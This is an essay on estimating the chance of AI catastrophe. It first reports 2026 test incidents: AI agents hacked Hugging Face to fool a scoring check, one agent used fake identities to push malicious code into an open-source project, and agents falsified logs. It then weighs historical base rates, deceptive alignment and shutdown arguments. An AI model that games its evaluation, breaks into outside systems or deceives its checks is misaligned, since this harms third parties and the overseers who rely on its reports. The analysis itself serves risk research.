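Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and had already reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July, after an alert about agents' activity inside its network, OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. It announced this the next day.

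Anthropic, a rival developer, then disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* lists this case among the events that preceded the British report described below.

### Ten runs in 122

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous abilities. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it had run a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

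In the most serious incident, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in a secure environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful. It cites this incident and those reported by OpenAI and Anthropic as signs that capable agents can do harm in research settings, not only when people misuse public models.

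Press coverage, such as CPO Magazine's *AI Agents Turn to Hacking and Deception in AISI Security Tests*, gave the result as "about 1 out of 12 runs". That average is correct, but the results differed widely between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
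| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

If AISI had used only Mythos 5, the headline figure might have been one run in five. Similarly, an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, and Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. A rate for "AI agents" in general therefore depends mostly on which models are in the sample.

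The runs were not independent either. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate, and later agents found them and reused the accounts it had set up. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. If the nine Mythos 5 runs had been independent, they would be consistent with a true share of about 11% to 35%, but the uncertainty is greater because they were not.

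The conditions also differed from ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits, though some agents went beyond their limits even with correct instructions. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside testing, and that there is no clear sign of it there.

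The share is probably far lower than 8% in ordinary use, but companies and the public run agents much more often than testers do. If the true share were a thousand times lower, a million runs would still include about 80 with actions of this kind. Nobody has the data to say whether a thousand is the right factor.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues had access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. An AI model sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour.

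| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that would score the test, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main reason was to understand or reach the scoring program. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how to fool that check. OpenAI had never installed such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

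In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that breaking into outside systems was "outside intended scope", but continued because its task was impossible and others were doing it. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. A search of all the records found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. Agents often tried to deceive automated checks but seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

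These events fit the category of misalignment, because the agents pursued a passing score by means their developers did not intend. Accident is a poor fit. Unlike a stuck valve or the Patriot's drifting clock, the events involved no broken component, and the agents chose each step while recognising that it was not allowed. Sabotage is also a poor fit, because the agents were not trying to damage Hugging Face, whereas the pilot of Germanwings 9525 flew into a mountain on purpose. The agents were more like students who break into an examiner's office to see the marking scheme. The events were not misuse either, since no person chose the harm.

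Ordinary human error also contributed. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks and a shared password for the package server, and resumed the tests too soon. Much of this would be familiar to an investigator from the aviation or nuclear industry. Because such errors contribute, how often these events happen depends on how developers set up their tests as well as on the model, and a rate measured under one setup may not hold under another.

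The evidence about motives has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the sorting, had taken part in the attack. Agents had also falsified the recorded output of some commands in at least 96 of the records. The cases the investigators saw were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. AISI is also unsure when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

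### What is missing from the record

METR keeps the nearest thing to a register of such events. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping limits and deception. Its sources explain much of what it contains:

- 18 cases came from METR's own tests, chosen as the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating.
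- 24 came from public documents, and 21 of those from Anthropic's reports on its own models.
- Companies shared the other two anonymously.

Anthropic's models account for by far the most known incidents, but this may be because the company publishes more, not because its models are more dangerous. METR says it cannot rule out that companies failed to notice or report much more severe incidents.

Exposure is unknown even for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, but removed some of the exact quantities from the METR report to protect its intellectual property. It is also unclear whether to count the attack as one event or 700. One agent found the way in and the rest followed, so a forecaster estimating frequency should count it once, like Fukushima. The number of agents that joined is better evidence of how far an attack can spread.

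The record also contains no severe outcomes. Reports on these cases describe stolen data, compromised servers and attempted deception, but no deaths. A handful of events with no common measure of loss is not enough to estimate how likely extreme losses are. This record is the best evidence of how AI agents get around controls, but it is not yet enough to estimate how often they will do so or how bad the worst case could be.

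Aviation collects these facts through rules that AI largely lacks. American airlines must notify federal accident investigators immediately after an accident and after certain other events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially through a system that NASA runs. The federal investigators decide what to examine and write the report, while the airline and the manufacturer provide technical help.

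METR's investigators worked on very different terms. OpenAI invited them, chose the dates they could examine and agreed on seven questions with them, none of which covered its safeguards, the extent of the break-in or whether there had been similar incidents. They had six days on its premises and could not run the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues say it cut nothing else important to their conclusions. They refused payment, but admit that in some of their judgement calls they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

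*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a legal duty modelled partly on rules in aviation and nuclear power. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write down its argument that the model is safe. It would then have to tell the government within 24 hours about any event that weakened that argument, even if nobody was harmed. This would be a clear improvement on relying on news reports, but it covers only models already available to the public. The OpenAI and AISI incidents happened in tests, and an unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so the rule would have to cover internal use to include cases like these.

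According to The Decoder, METR has also said that independent investigators would need to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search training data to find out how often similar incidents had occurred. That search could give forecasters their first count of such incidents, along with the number of training runs in which one could have happened.

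## Published priors built from past technologies

No one has yet measured AI incidents against the amount of AI use, so a forecaster who wants a starting probability for an AI catastrophe has to base it on other events. Two people have published detailed attempts. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, counted the deadliest events on record in a LessWrong essay on the historical rate of catastrophes. Zach Freitas-Groff compared AI with new species, dangerous inventions and defective products.

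### Eleven catastrophes since 1500

Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and compared each death toll with the world's population at the time. He considered adding technological disasters but left them out because their death tolls were much smaller. The seventeen global catastrophes on his list were eight famines, five wars and four epidemics.

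Eleven of the seventeen global catastrophes happened after 1500, which gives a rate of about 2% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one global catastrophe from any cause in the next 25 years is about 40%.

For larger events, Steinhardt uses a power law with a tail exponent of about 1, which fits the events that killed at least 1% of humanity. Events that kill 10% are therefore a tenth as likely as events that kill 1%, with a probability of 0.2% a year or 5% in 25 years. The power law fits smaller events poorly, since it implies an event that kills 0.1% of humanity every five years, but the record has one only about every twelve. Some smaller events may be missing from the record, or a different curve may fit better.

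The rate may also have changed. Steinhardt's tests found no trend between 1500 and 1900, and he suspects that the cluster of catastrophes between 1850 and 1950 is due to better records. No catastrophe has reached the 1% threshold since the early 1960s. At 2% a year, the chance of a gap that long is about 27%, so the quiet period is only weak evidence that the world has become safer.

No technologies appear on the list, so Steinhardt does not raise his estimate just because a technology is new. He asks whether it resembles the causes of past catastrophes, including extinctions of other species. He finds that these causes either start out enormous, like a change in climate, or can grow by copying themselves or coordinating, like germs, invasive species and groups of people. AI systems can copy themselves, adapt to new data and learn to work together, so he expects AI to add 10 percentage points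 to the 5% chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years.

Those 10 points are a judgement, and they are twice the base rate they adjust. The list shows what past catastrophes had in common, but not how often things with those properties cause catastrophes. Most new germs kill few people, and Steinhardt notes that most predators and pathogens never wipe out another species.

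### Five comparisons for extinction

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* estimates the chance that AI more capable than people will cause human extinction by 2070. Extinction is a far stricter threshold than a global catastrophe. The table shows the range of estimates within each comparison and Freitas-Groff's average, which gives less weight to estimates that seem redundant or less plausible.

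| Comparison | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New species more capable than their rivals | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |
| Inventions that could have seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI incidents so far | 0 | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Defective products | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |

(The published maximum for AI incidents is 0.1%, but that repeats the ten-year figure. Fifty years at the highest annual rate gives 0.5%.)

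The weighted average across all five is 3.75%. Freitas-Groff also calculates a geometric mean, which gives tiny estimates much more influence. For example, the ordinary average of 1% and 0.0001% is about 0.5%, while their geometric mean is 0.01%. Using the geometric mean, the combined estimate is 0.03%, more than 100 times lower than the weighted average. The overall range is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

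New species have the most weight and the highest average, so they account for most of the 3.75%. About half of all species of very large animals died out after humans arrived. But humans may be a special case, since no other ape has caused such extinctions, so Freitas-Groff also gives estimates that count other primates as trials. Dividing the 50% by the eight species of great ape gives 6%, and dividing it by some 450 species of primate gives 0.1%.

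Rates for products vary even more. Manufacturers recall 58.5% of American car models within 50 years, and 8% because of a defect that could kill. Makers or regulators withdraw 1.35% of new drugs for safety reasons. But Freitas-Groff puts the chance that a defect kills a particular car owner at about 1 in 27 million, and thinks this reference class tells us little about AI. A recall also means somebody found the defect in time to fix it, so recall rates partly measure how well the safety system works.

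Estimates based on AI's own accident record are the weakest. No standard curve passes a test of fit to the few AI incidents that have killed people, so extending one to eight billion deaths is close to guesswork. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that such a trend would probably imply a very low risk, but that the estimate would apply only to current AI.

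*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* also estimates that AI might control 5% to 60% of the resources now available to humans. The evidence includes the half of the world's land that people use and the share of wealth that companies and governments hold. AI control of resources is closer to a lasting loss of human control, but differs from it because people might choose what an AI does with the resources it manages.

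### Nine inventions or 81

The comparison with past inventions most resembles the accident records of dams and aircraft. Freitas-Groff searched a timeline of historic inventions for those that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared would end humanity. None did, so with a Jeffreys prior the zero-event formula gives a probability of 0.5 / (1 + n) that the next such invention will, where n is the number found.

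Counting broad categories gives 5.0%, so n is 9. Counting individual inventions gives 0.61%, so n is about 81. A third method applies the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly fear to the past and gives 6.3%, so n is about 7.

The table shows these figures recalculated with two other priors. The sceptical one, Beta(0.01, 0.99), has a mean of 1% and carries as much weight as a single trial.

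| Threatening inventions | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11.1% | 6.3% | 0.13% |
| 9 | 9.1% | 5.0% | 0.10% |
| 81 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.01% |

Every cell is based on the same record, yet the highest estimate is about 900 times the lowest. Nine harmless inventions also don't rule out a very high risk. If each had carried a 40% chance of extinction, humanity would have had a 1% chance of surviving all nine.

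Two other results show how little the estimate depends on the danger itself. Freitas-Groff gets 4.5% for extinction within ten years and 5.0% within 50, although the second period is five times as long. The small difference presumably arises because fewer inventions are old enough to have a 50-year record. The formula also gives the same 5.0% chance for a disaster that kills 80 million people, or 1% of humanity, as for extinction, because no invention has caused either. The two estimates can't both be right. If Steinhardt's curve held all the way up to extinction, extinction would be 100 times rarer than the smaller disaster.

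Freitas-Groff thinks the 5.0% figure should perhaps serve as an upper bound, because the Jeffreys prior starts at 50% and ignores other evidence, such as how long humans have already survived.

### A past that left survivors

Another difficulty is that anyone counting past extinctions could only find zero, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this gap in the record the anthropic shadow, and argued that it leads people to underestimate the risk of disasters that few would survive. Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, and that one disaster in ten leaves survivors. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 avoid the disaster, five recover from it, and in the other 45 everyone dies. People are still alive in 55 worlds, and 50 of those, or 91%, have had no disaster.

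The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes that the historical record is biased by the fact that only survivors can examine it. One reason to agree with him is that survival is evidence of safety. A diver whose air supply has worked on 100 dives can conclude that it is reliable, even though she would not have lived to observe a failure.

The disagreement affects how much a history without a disaster should lower a forecaster's belief in a high risk. Suppose a forecaster initially considers a 1% and a 50% chance of disaster equally likely, and one disaster in ten leaves survivors. If survival counts as evidence, the probability of a history without a disaster is 99% under the 1% risk and 50% under the 50% risk, and the forecaster's belief in the 50% risk falls to 34%. If the forecaster takes survival for granted, the probabilities are 99.9% and 91%, and the belief falls only to 48%.

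Thomas has the better argument, because humanity's survival was never guaranteed. The dispute also matters less for accident records than for extinction, because people survive to record airline crashes, dam failures and even an event that kills 1% of the world's population. Freitas-Groff thinks the problem mainly affects natural threats such as asteroids, since nuclear and biological risks are too recent for it to have had much effect.

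### Sceptical and concerned forecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records on other questions, spent months estimating threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave more than 12%, and another quarter gave less than 0.25%.

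The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The study has since appeared in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

Past technologies seem to have mattered mainly through the weight each side gave them. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account, attributes the disagreement less to evidence than to whether people relied on base rates for technological catastrophes or on the features that make AI unusual. The sceptics' 0.12% is for existential catastrophe, which covers more than extinction, yet it is lower than every estimate Freitas-Groff got from past inventions. They therefore can't have used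 only a zero count and a neutral prior, and must also have thought that such a catastrophe is very hard to cause, or started from a much lower prior.

A forecaster would need evidence about 200 times more likely if AI will cause a catastrophe than if it won't to move from 0.12% to 20%. Steinhardt's adjustment from 5% to 15% needs evidence only about three times more likely.

The Field Guide also describes a September 2025 follow-up, which found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that AI systems then achieved. This weakens any part of the sceptics' case that relied on slow progress, but it closes little of the gap. Even if the sceptics had given dangerous AI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2100, and now became certain it would, their 0.12% estimate would rise to just 1.2%.

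### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these probabilities. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record, and that forecasts of AI extinction have none of these. Asteroids are an exception among extinction risks, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor think past extinctions and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

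They also argue that nobody could detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, telling them apart confidently with a common scoring rule would take on the order of 100 million forecasts.

Most of that difficulty comes from the setup. Roughly 1,000 questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones and every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Dams, reactors and aircraft could supply such questions, so researchers could test whether someone overestimates the chance of rare accidents. The stronger part of the objection is that skill at forecasting dam failures might not carry over to AI.

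Readers replied to the essay that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They partly answer this in a footnote, where they put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a reasonable rule for new laws, but it is not evidence that the risk is low.

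Other defenders of forecasting argue that a number is clearer than a word like "negligible", and that changes in it are informative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while published commentary was still divided. Russia invaded on 24 February. However, those forecasters got new evidence from troop movements every week and learned the outcome within months, so they could correct their estimates much more than people making estimates for 2100 can.

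Another reader pointed out that the probability of an AI catastrophe has no clear baseline. For an asteroid strike, the baseline is the chance that one arrives if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on controlling their systems as part of making them useful. Accident rates also depend on safety work. The rate of 0.11 fatal accidents per million jet departures comes from an industry with licensed pilots, regular inspections and mandatory investigations, so a forecaster who applies it to AI also assumes a comparable safety effort.

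## Whether accident rates apply to a system that pursues goals

Airlines' low accident rate depends on people's intentions as well as on safety work, because nearly everyone involved wants the aircraft to land safely. Some people who worry about AI think that such a rate says little about a system with goals of its own. Their argument has four steps:

1. An accident rate applies to a new case only if, for all the forecaster knows, that case could be any member of the class behind the rate.
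2. Accident rates come from failures that do not respond to safeguards, such as a valve that sticks.
3. A misaligned AI system would choose its actions, and would respond to a safeguard by looking for a way around it.
4. Accident rates therefore do not apply to misaligned AI, and they probably understate the risk.

The objection that AI systems pursue goals is better than the objection that AI is new, since every technology was once new. Pursuing goals should change how often safeguards fail. But the conclusion that past accident rates are the wrong ones to use is separate from the conclusion that they are too low, and the first could be true even if the second is false.

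### Choosing the class

A factory can apply its defect rate to the next item off the line because nothing distinguishes that item from the rest. When something does distinguish a case, the forecaster has to choose which group's rate to use. The seventeen-year-old driver, for example, was in a low-risk group by state and a high-risk group by age. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and many think it refutes the view that a probability is simply a frequency.

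Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem also affects the main rivals to frequentism, including some versions of the view that a probability is a degree of belief. Forecasters can avoid the problem by reporting whatever they happen to believe, but then it is unclear why anyone should act on the number. Hájek treats every probability as conditional. A driver has one chance of crashing given the state they live in and another given both their state and their age, and neither is the "real" one. A forecaster still has to decide which to use.

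People on both sides of the AI debate have to choose a reference class, whether they compare AI with dams or with an invasive species. In Freitas-Groff's estimates, the average chance of extinction ranged from 0.005% to 6.7% depending on the class chosen.

Hardly anyone could use an accident rate if it applied only to cases that nobody could tell apart from the rest of the class. It is more reasonable to say that a known difference undermines a rate to the extent that it affects how often things go wrong, or how badly. An airline that buys a new type of jet knows that it differs from the older fleet, but its managers can still start from the older jets' rate and adjust. By Airbus' figures, a forecaster who ignored the difference between the two newest generations of jets would have been wrong by a factor of 3.5, which is small compared with the disagreements about AI.

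In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that predicting outcomes for many individuals at once is much easier than determining one individual's probability. An insurer with a million policies can check whether its predictions hold among young drivers, rural drivers and young rural drivers, and correct them where they don't. Roth and Tolbert say that the same tools cannot settle the probability of a single case. A company that runs millions of AI agents could use them to predict everyday failures, but an AI catastrophe is a single case.

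### Accidents that adapt

Unlike valves, the people who operate them respond to safeguards. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen cites court reports on Bhopal, Chernobyl, the 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, Belgium. He concludes that the organisations had moved steadily towards these accidents under pressure to cut costs, and that coincidences of independent failures did not cause them.

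Rasmussen pictures work as a space with three edges. Beyond one, the company goes bankrupt; beyond another, the staff have more work than they will accept; and beyond the third, they lose control and an accident can happen. Managers push away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and workers move away from overload by finding easier ways to do the job. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, and the two pressures turn these variations into a steady drift towards the third edge. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while they continue.

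Backup systems hide the drift, because nothing happens when staff neglect one of them. Suppose a plant has three safeguards, and each is out of order on one day in 100. If the lapses are independent, all three are out of order on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. If the plant cuts maintenance to save money and each safeguard is then out of order on one day in five, all three are out of order on one day in 125. The plant runs normally on nearly all of those days, so the staff may see no reason to worry.

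The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. Rasmussen traces the disaster to decisions across several organisations. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, lorry companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers, all of which made the ship less stable. Managers had also put the crew under time pressure and moved the ferry to a port where they had to dock differently. Each decision made sense to the people who made it, but none of them could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen thinks that if an extra precaution had prevented the final mistake, another mistake would very likely have caused an accident later.

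People also adapt to safety equipment. Researchers found that drivers compensated for anti-lock brakes, and saw similar changes in behaviour after separate bicycle paths were introduced. One explanation is that people keep the risk they perceive at a constant level. Rasmussen thinks they stay close to the point where they would lose control, even when equipment moves that point. He warns that an improvement can make things worse if it leaves less room to recover from a mistake.

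Accident rates therefore already reflect many of the ways people respond to safeguards. The death rate on American roads, for example, is measured after drivers have adjusted to seat belts, airbags and better brakes. The second step of the argument is false as a general claim about accidents.

The distinction between accidents and the behaviour of a system that pursues goals still partly holds, because nobody in Rasmussen's cases was trying to get past a safeguard. The ferry company's managers wanted to save money, and safety suffered as a side effect. They had turned down captains' requests for a light on the bridge to show whether the bow doors were open. Such a light would probably have prevented the disaster, because the captain did not want to sail with the doors open. Rasmussen's preferred remedy, showing people where the limit of safe operation is and letting them practise near it,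 also helps people who want to stay safe. A system pursuing a goal beyond that limit could use the same information to find a gap in the safeguards.

An organisation may drift for years, which gives inspectors time to notice, but the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did most of their damage within days.

Rasmussen's cases, like those in other accident investigations, cover only companies that had disasters, so they do not show how many companies drift for decades without one.

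### AI as normal technology

The argument also assumes that advanced AI systems would work against their operators and could get past the controls. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool, like electricity or the internet, that people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

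They accept that AI will keep becoming more capable, but they think people can stop capable systems from gaining power, meaning the ability to change the world around them. Engineers can already do this in many ways, such as giving a program access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, installing circuit breakers that halt it at a set threshold, and using simple, reliable systems to supervise more capable ones.

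Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary business practice to filter out dangerous systems. In a famous thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to do it. They reply with the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals, they argue, its owners will switch it off and redesign it, long before anyone lets such a system make important decisions.

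They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the risk may really be zero and research could find out. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is not speculative in this sense, because the outcome depends on events that nobody can measure in advance.

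*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that AI is more like the nuclear case, because the outcome depends on billions of decisions about how to use it. Each side is probably right about part of the question. Researchers can investigate whether a certain way of training AI produces systems that work against their operators, but not how widely companies and armies will use such systems. In any case, a "speculative" risk is not necessarily an unlikely one, and 2% was the right figure to plan with until astronomers had better measurements.

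The reply also disputes that users will test AI thoroughly before they trust it. It points out that the American armed forces already use AI widely, and that developers in a race have reasons to accept errors if that lets them move faster. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so the military example does not refute them, but a forecast of the total risk has to include military AI.

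Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that markets reward safety comes mainly from driverless cars. Waymo was cautious and now leads, while Uber and Cruise had weaker safety records and left the business. Even with Tesla included, the sample is only four companies. Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a counterexample, since its harms are hard to trace to a product and companies have put less effort into safety. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. If an AI system hid its failures, they would be hard to trace to it, so customers would have little reason to drop it.

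The incidents of 2026 show a larger gap in the filtering argument. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while they were still being tested, before any customer could reject them. A system that can reach the internet during a test can do harm before anyone gives it important work.

A misaligned system might also behave well during tests and change later, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this an important but ordinary engineering problem. They note that developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception. Airlines can't examine a pilot's mind this way, so comparing AI systems to pilots who crashed deliberately may be too pessimistic. The 2026 reply argues that the problem may not be ordinary and may not have a solution. Neither side estimates how often deception would be detected.

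Part of their optimism rests on two predictions: that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The 2026 reply says evidence is already refuting both. It cites a projection by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027, and an experiment in which GPT-4 usually out-argued people when it had personal information about them. Neither settles the matter, because the projection is that AI will match the best forecasters, not beat them, and the experiment tested whether GPT-4 could win debates, not whether it could persuade people to do something costly.

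The idea that a misaligned AI would work around safeguards is therefore a hypothesis about future systems, with some support from present ones. A forecaster has to give it a probability, and none of these arguments justifies a value near 0 or 1.

### No second try

In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Adler explains why some people use engineering history to argue for more pessimism. Yudkowsky and Soares, two of the founders of AI safety research, consider what would happen if someone used methods like today's to build a superintelligence, an AI that exceeds all of humanity at almost every mental task.

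Their main worry is the gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and "after", when it could do both. Researchers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it on the first try.

Space probes have a similar gap between testing and use, because engineers can only approximate the conditions of a Mars landing until the craft arrives there. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander during its descent in 1999. But Adler, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, points out that NASA could pay for another attempt. Nuclear reactors are dangerous in a different way, because a small change can make their power run away. Engineers know where the limit is for a reactor, but nobody knows a comparable limit for AI. In fresh uranium fuel, about 0.65% of the neutrons emerge with a delay, which makes the reaction slow enough to control.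 If each generation of neutrons outnumbers the last by more than that share, power can multiply within a fraction of a second.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue, without relying on an accident rate, that if careful engineers have failed at easier and better-understood problems, people will probably fail at a harder one. *A Cursed Problem*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the difficulty to basic features of the problem.

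The engineering record only partly supports this argument, because some first attempts succeed. Viking 1, NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, touched down safely in 1976, after pictures from orbit had led NASA to reject the original landing site as too rough. At the 13.4% risk of failure that NASA's analysts estimated for new rockets, most first flights would succeed. But those rockets reuse parts that have flown before, and a superintelligence would have no such history.

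Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people can cross the gap gradually, because they deploy AI in steps. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to walking through a minefield and guessing that each step might not be fatal. Which view is right depends on whether the risk falls with each step. If each step carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, 50 steps carry a 39% chance. If people learn enough from each step to halve the risk of the next, the total chance is only about 2%. Learning that fast requires failures that people notice, survive and understand, which the industries with falling accident rates had.

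Adler considers another way to get more than one try, which is to detect a misaligned system early and switch it off. One objection is that the detection scheme must then work the first time. Adler is torn about this objection, which is weaker than it seems. Operators can test a reactor's shutdown system many times without melting the core, and that system is much simpler than the reactor. Developers could likewise rehearse switching off weaker AI systems, but the rehearsals would be weak evidence if a stronger system could recognise them or anticipate being switched off.

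Yudkowsky and Soares base their book's confident prediction mostly on an argument about what a superintelligence would be like, which Adler divides into three claims. Its goals would differ from those its makers intended, it could achieve them best without thriving humans, and it would be able to kill everyone. A forecaster who gives each claim a 25% chance, assuming the previous ones are true, gets a 1.6% chance that all three are true. That figure assumes someone builds a superintelligence, so the overall probability is lower. Adler is less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares, but thinks that even 1% or 2% would be an outlandish risk to accept.

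### Which way the error runs

If accident rates do not carry over to goal-directed AI, they could overestimate its risk as well as underestimate it. A system that chooses its actions can choose to prevent an accident, as one Lion Air crew did by cutting power to the motor that was pushing their aircraft's nose down. An AI system that shared its operators' aims might catch faults that they missed.

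Suppose that an ordinary fault gets past a safety barrier 1% of the time. A goal-directed system that helps its operators cuts this to 0.1%. One that works against them and can try 100 routes gets through 63% of the time, as in the first section's example. If the chance that a system is hostile is q, the barrier fails on average with probability

(1 − q) × 0.1% + q × 63%

This equals 1% when q is about 1.4%. The ordinary rate overstates the danger when q is lower than that and understates it when q is higher. Although the helpful system is ten times safer than the ordinary one, a 1-in-70 chance that the system is hostile is enough to cancel the benefit.

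The asymmetry is a good reason to expect accident rates to understate the risk, but it depends on the hostile system having 100 routes to try. With only two routes, the system would get through 2% of the time, and the ordinary rate would be too low only if q were above about 47%. Keeping systems away from power, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, reduces the number of routes.

Accident rates could also overstate the risk, because a dam always has water behind it, while an AI system capable of a global catastrophe may never exist. Estimates from past inventions have a separate upward bias, since a neutral prior can give a 5% risk for the next invention after nine harmless ones. So even if accident rates do not apply to AI, it does not follow that they probably understate the risk, though that is plausible.

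### Mixing the classes

A forecaster who cannot decide which class AI belongs to can use both. Suppose that an accident-based class gives a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over some period, a class of goal-directed threats gives 5%, and the forecaster thinks each equally likely to be the right one. The combined estimate is

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 5% = 2.55%

The two inputs are only illustrations. The second class contributes 2.5 of the 2.55 percentage points, or 98% of the total.

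The forecaster believes that one of two descriptions is correct but does not know which, so the rules of probability require the ordinary weighted average. Some forecasters would take a geometric mean instead, which gives 0.71%. That can be a sensible way to combine several people's opinions, which is a different problem.

| Case | Accident class | Goal-directed class | Weight on goal-directed class | Combined estimate |
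|---|---|---|---|---|
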